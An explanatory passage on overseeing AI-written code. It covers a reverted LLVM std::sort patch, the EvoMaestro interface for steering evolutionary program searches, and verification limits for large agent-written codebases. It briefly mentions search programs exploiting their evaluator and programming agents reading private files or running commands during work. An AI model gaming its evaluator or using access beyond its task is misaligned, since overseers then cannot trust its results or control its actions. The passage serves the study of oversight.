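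### A human-written change to the same file

The alternative to AI-written code is usually code written by people, and people also make mistakes that reviewers miss. LLVM's `std::sort` allows a direct comparison, because a human-written change to the same file went through review around the same time as AlphaDev's routines.

On 30 March 2022, nine days before AlphaDev's routines were added, a contributor proposed a change to how `std::sort` handles long lists (nilayvaish, 2022, *Modify std::sort*). The function repeatedly picks one element, the *pivot*, and moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other. The new code used BlockQuickSort, a published method that records the results of many comparisons as a row of bits before moving any elements. This avoids most of the hard-to-predict branches.

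On lists of 262,144 random integers, the new code took half as long, a far larger speedup than AlphaDev's routines had achieved on lists of that length. But it was 13% slower when the integers were already sorted and 48% slower when they were all equal.

Much of the review was about this trade-off. The contributor argued for the change by citing a weighted average saving of about 15% across the benchmarks, and Gelmi, who had submitted AlphaDev's routines, supported the change. Developers also measured how much it would enlarge Android apps and found that it added about 66 kilobytes to Chrome. Dionne accepted the patch in November, found a mistake in the updated version in early December, and accepted it again on 20 December. The process took almost nine months, compared with eleven weeks for AlphaDev's patch.

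Three months later, Dionne proposed removing the change from LLVM 16, which had already been released. Dionne (2023) explained in *Revert the bitset sort optimization* that the new code could read memory outside the list if a programmer supplied an invalid comparator.

C++ requires a comparator to follow certain rules. For example, no element may count as less than itself. A programmer who writes `<=` instead of `<` breaks this rule. Part of `std::sort` inserts elements one at a time, with a loop that does roughly this:

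```python
# move x left until the element before it is not larger
while less(x, a[j - 1]):
    a[j] = a[j - 1]
    j = j - 1
a[j] = x
```

To save time, the loop doesn't check whether it has reached the start of the list. With a valid comparator it doesn't need to, because an earlier step has placed a pivot no larger than *x* to the left, and the loop stops there. But if every element is 5 and the comparator is `<=`, every comparison returns true, and the loop continues past the start of the list into whatever the program has stored there.

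The old `std::sort` had the same weakness. Another contributor, danlark, pointed out that it could crash on 31 elements if the comparator always returned true. The new version used the unchecked loop on shorter lists, so programs that had worked for years despite an invalid comparator could now fail. Dionne tried turning off just that loop, but the problems remained, and only removing the whole change reliably fixed them.

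The new code was correct by the C++ standard. A formal proof that it sorts every list with every *valid* comparator would have succeeded without revealing the problem. Dionne agreed that an invalid comparator is technically the user's mistake, but did not think silently reading the wrong memory was an acceptable response. The reversal for LLVM 16 followed on 3 April 2023, according to Dionne's commit message.

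The developers kept BlockQuickSort for later versions and added checks around it. According to LLVM's commit log, there are now three kinds:

- Cheap checks stop the function from reading outside the list. They run only if the user turns them on, and when Dionne added them in March 2023, an estimated 99.9% of users had not enabled such checks.
- A debugging mode tests each answer from the comparator by asking the same question the other way round, which can double the number of comparisons.
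- The same mode tests the comparator more thoroughly on up to 100 elements of the sorted list.

AlphaDev's routines avoid this danger. Sort3 reads and writes the same three positions whatever the comparisons return, so it can't go past the end of a list. Dionne restricted the routines to simple comparators to protect performance, but this also keeps invalid comparators away from them.

These two patches show that knowing who wrote the code and having months to review it are not enough to ensure that it is safe. In both reviews, the important problems came from how the new code would interact with other people's comparators. A single pair of patches can't show whether people or AI systems write safer code, especially since the human-written change was much larger and did more.

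### Overseeing the search as well as the result

People can also watch the search and intervene before it finishes. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, built a tool for this after interviewing eight engineers and researchers about ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs in much the same way as AlphaEvolve.

The participants could see every program, score and edit from a run of 50 programs, and found this overwhelming. One complained that there was lots of information but none of it helped. They wanted to know what idea each program was trying and which ideas were working. A computer scientist who helped design the tool had been pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what they did.

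EvoMaestro draws the search as a tree and highlights any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. It also includes a language model that explains the code. The user can intervene in four ways:

- *Suggest* tells the model in plain language how to change a program.
- *Merge* asks it to combine two programs.
- *Ban* stops the search from using a program as a parent again.
- The pace controls let the search run freely, pause after each generation or produce one program at a time.

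The same computer scientist used it for about 16 hours over a week, on a problem about routing data in a large computing cluster. He noticed that the best program finished within 20 seconds, although the rules allowed 50. He suggested that it keep searching until just before the limit, which raised its score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the result with another program's method raised the score to 45,000, and the best score by the end was 45,800. He wrote no code himself. He was a co-author of the paper and so more motivated than most users would be, and Liang and colleagues present his work only as an illustration.

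In a comparison, 12 people spent 25 minutes with EvoMaestro and 25 minutes with ShinkaEvolve's own interface. They rated how well they could understand the search on a seven-point scale, averaging 6.2 with EvoMaestro and 4.7 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. They also reported less mental workload and much less frustration with EvoMaestro. The AI-written explanations of code got the highest rating of any feature, at 6.4.

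These are ratings of how well people felt they understood. The study didn't measure whether they caught more faults or ended up with better programs. Some participants said that being able to intervene made the results easier to trust, but that helps only if the results are trustworthy. Liang and colleagues warn that the explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that users may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

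A search can also produce too many programs for people to follow. The week-long search produced just over 200. At the same rate, following the two million programs in one of FunSearch's searches would take about 160,000 hours, or 80 years of full-time work, even without reading most of them closely. In searches of that size, people have to rely on software to choose which programs they see.

Still, overseeing the search as it runs can catch things that a final check can't. Someone who notices halfway through that the best programs are all exploiting the evaluator can ban them and fix the scoring before the search ends. This gives people more control over what the search produces, but it doesn't reveal why the language model proposes one edit over another.

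### From ten lines to a whole codebase

Most AI-written software is very different from a priority function. A programming agent building an application may write hundreds of files that store data, communicate over a network and depend on other people's code. Such software lacks several of the advantages of discovered programs.

The first property an application loses is the narrow connection with the outside world. The Borg rule can only return a score, and Borg controls how that score is used. An application may have permission to send messages, spend money or delete records, so its mistakes can do more than produce a bad ranking. Its behavior may also change as its stored data changes, which makes failures harder to reproduce.

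Small risks also add up. Suppose that a reviewer is so careful that each function has only a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault that the reviewer has missed. One function is then 99.9% likely to be free of such faults. For 5,000 functions, if the faults are independent, the chance that all of them are is

$$0.999^{5000}\approx 0.7\%$$

Even this leaves out faults that don't belong to any single function, like the one that arose between `std::sort` and its users' comparators.

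Tegmark and Omohundro propose handling large programs by dividing them into small parts, each with its own specification and proof. The quantum-programming agents showed that this can work by building on one another's verified programs without reviewing the code. People have also verified some large systems, including an operating-system core called seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. In 2025, Tegmark's group was working on verifying the messaging app Signal. But someone still has to specify what each part should do and how the parts fit together. That is feasible for encryption, where the requirements are exact, but much harder for something like a shopping site, where many of them are matters of judgement.

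FunSearch's language model could affect things only through the functions it supplied, but a programming agent may also read private files, install software and run commands on a company's computers before it delivers any code. Reading every line of the finished application, or even proving it correct, does not reveal those actions. To oversee them, people need to limit what the agent can access while it works and record what it does.
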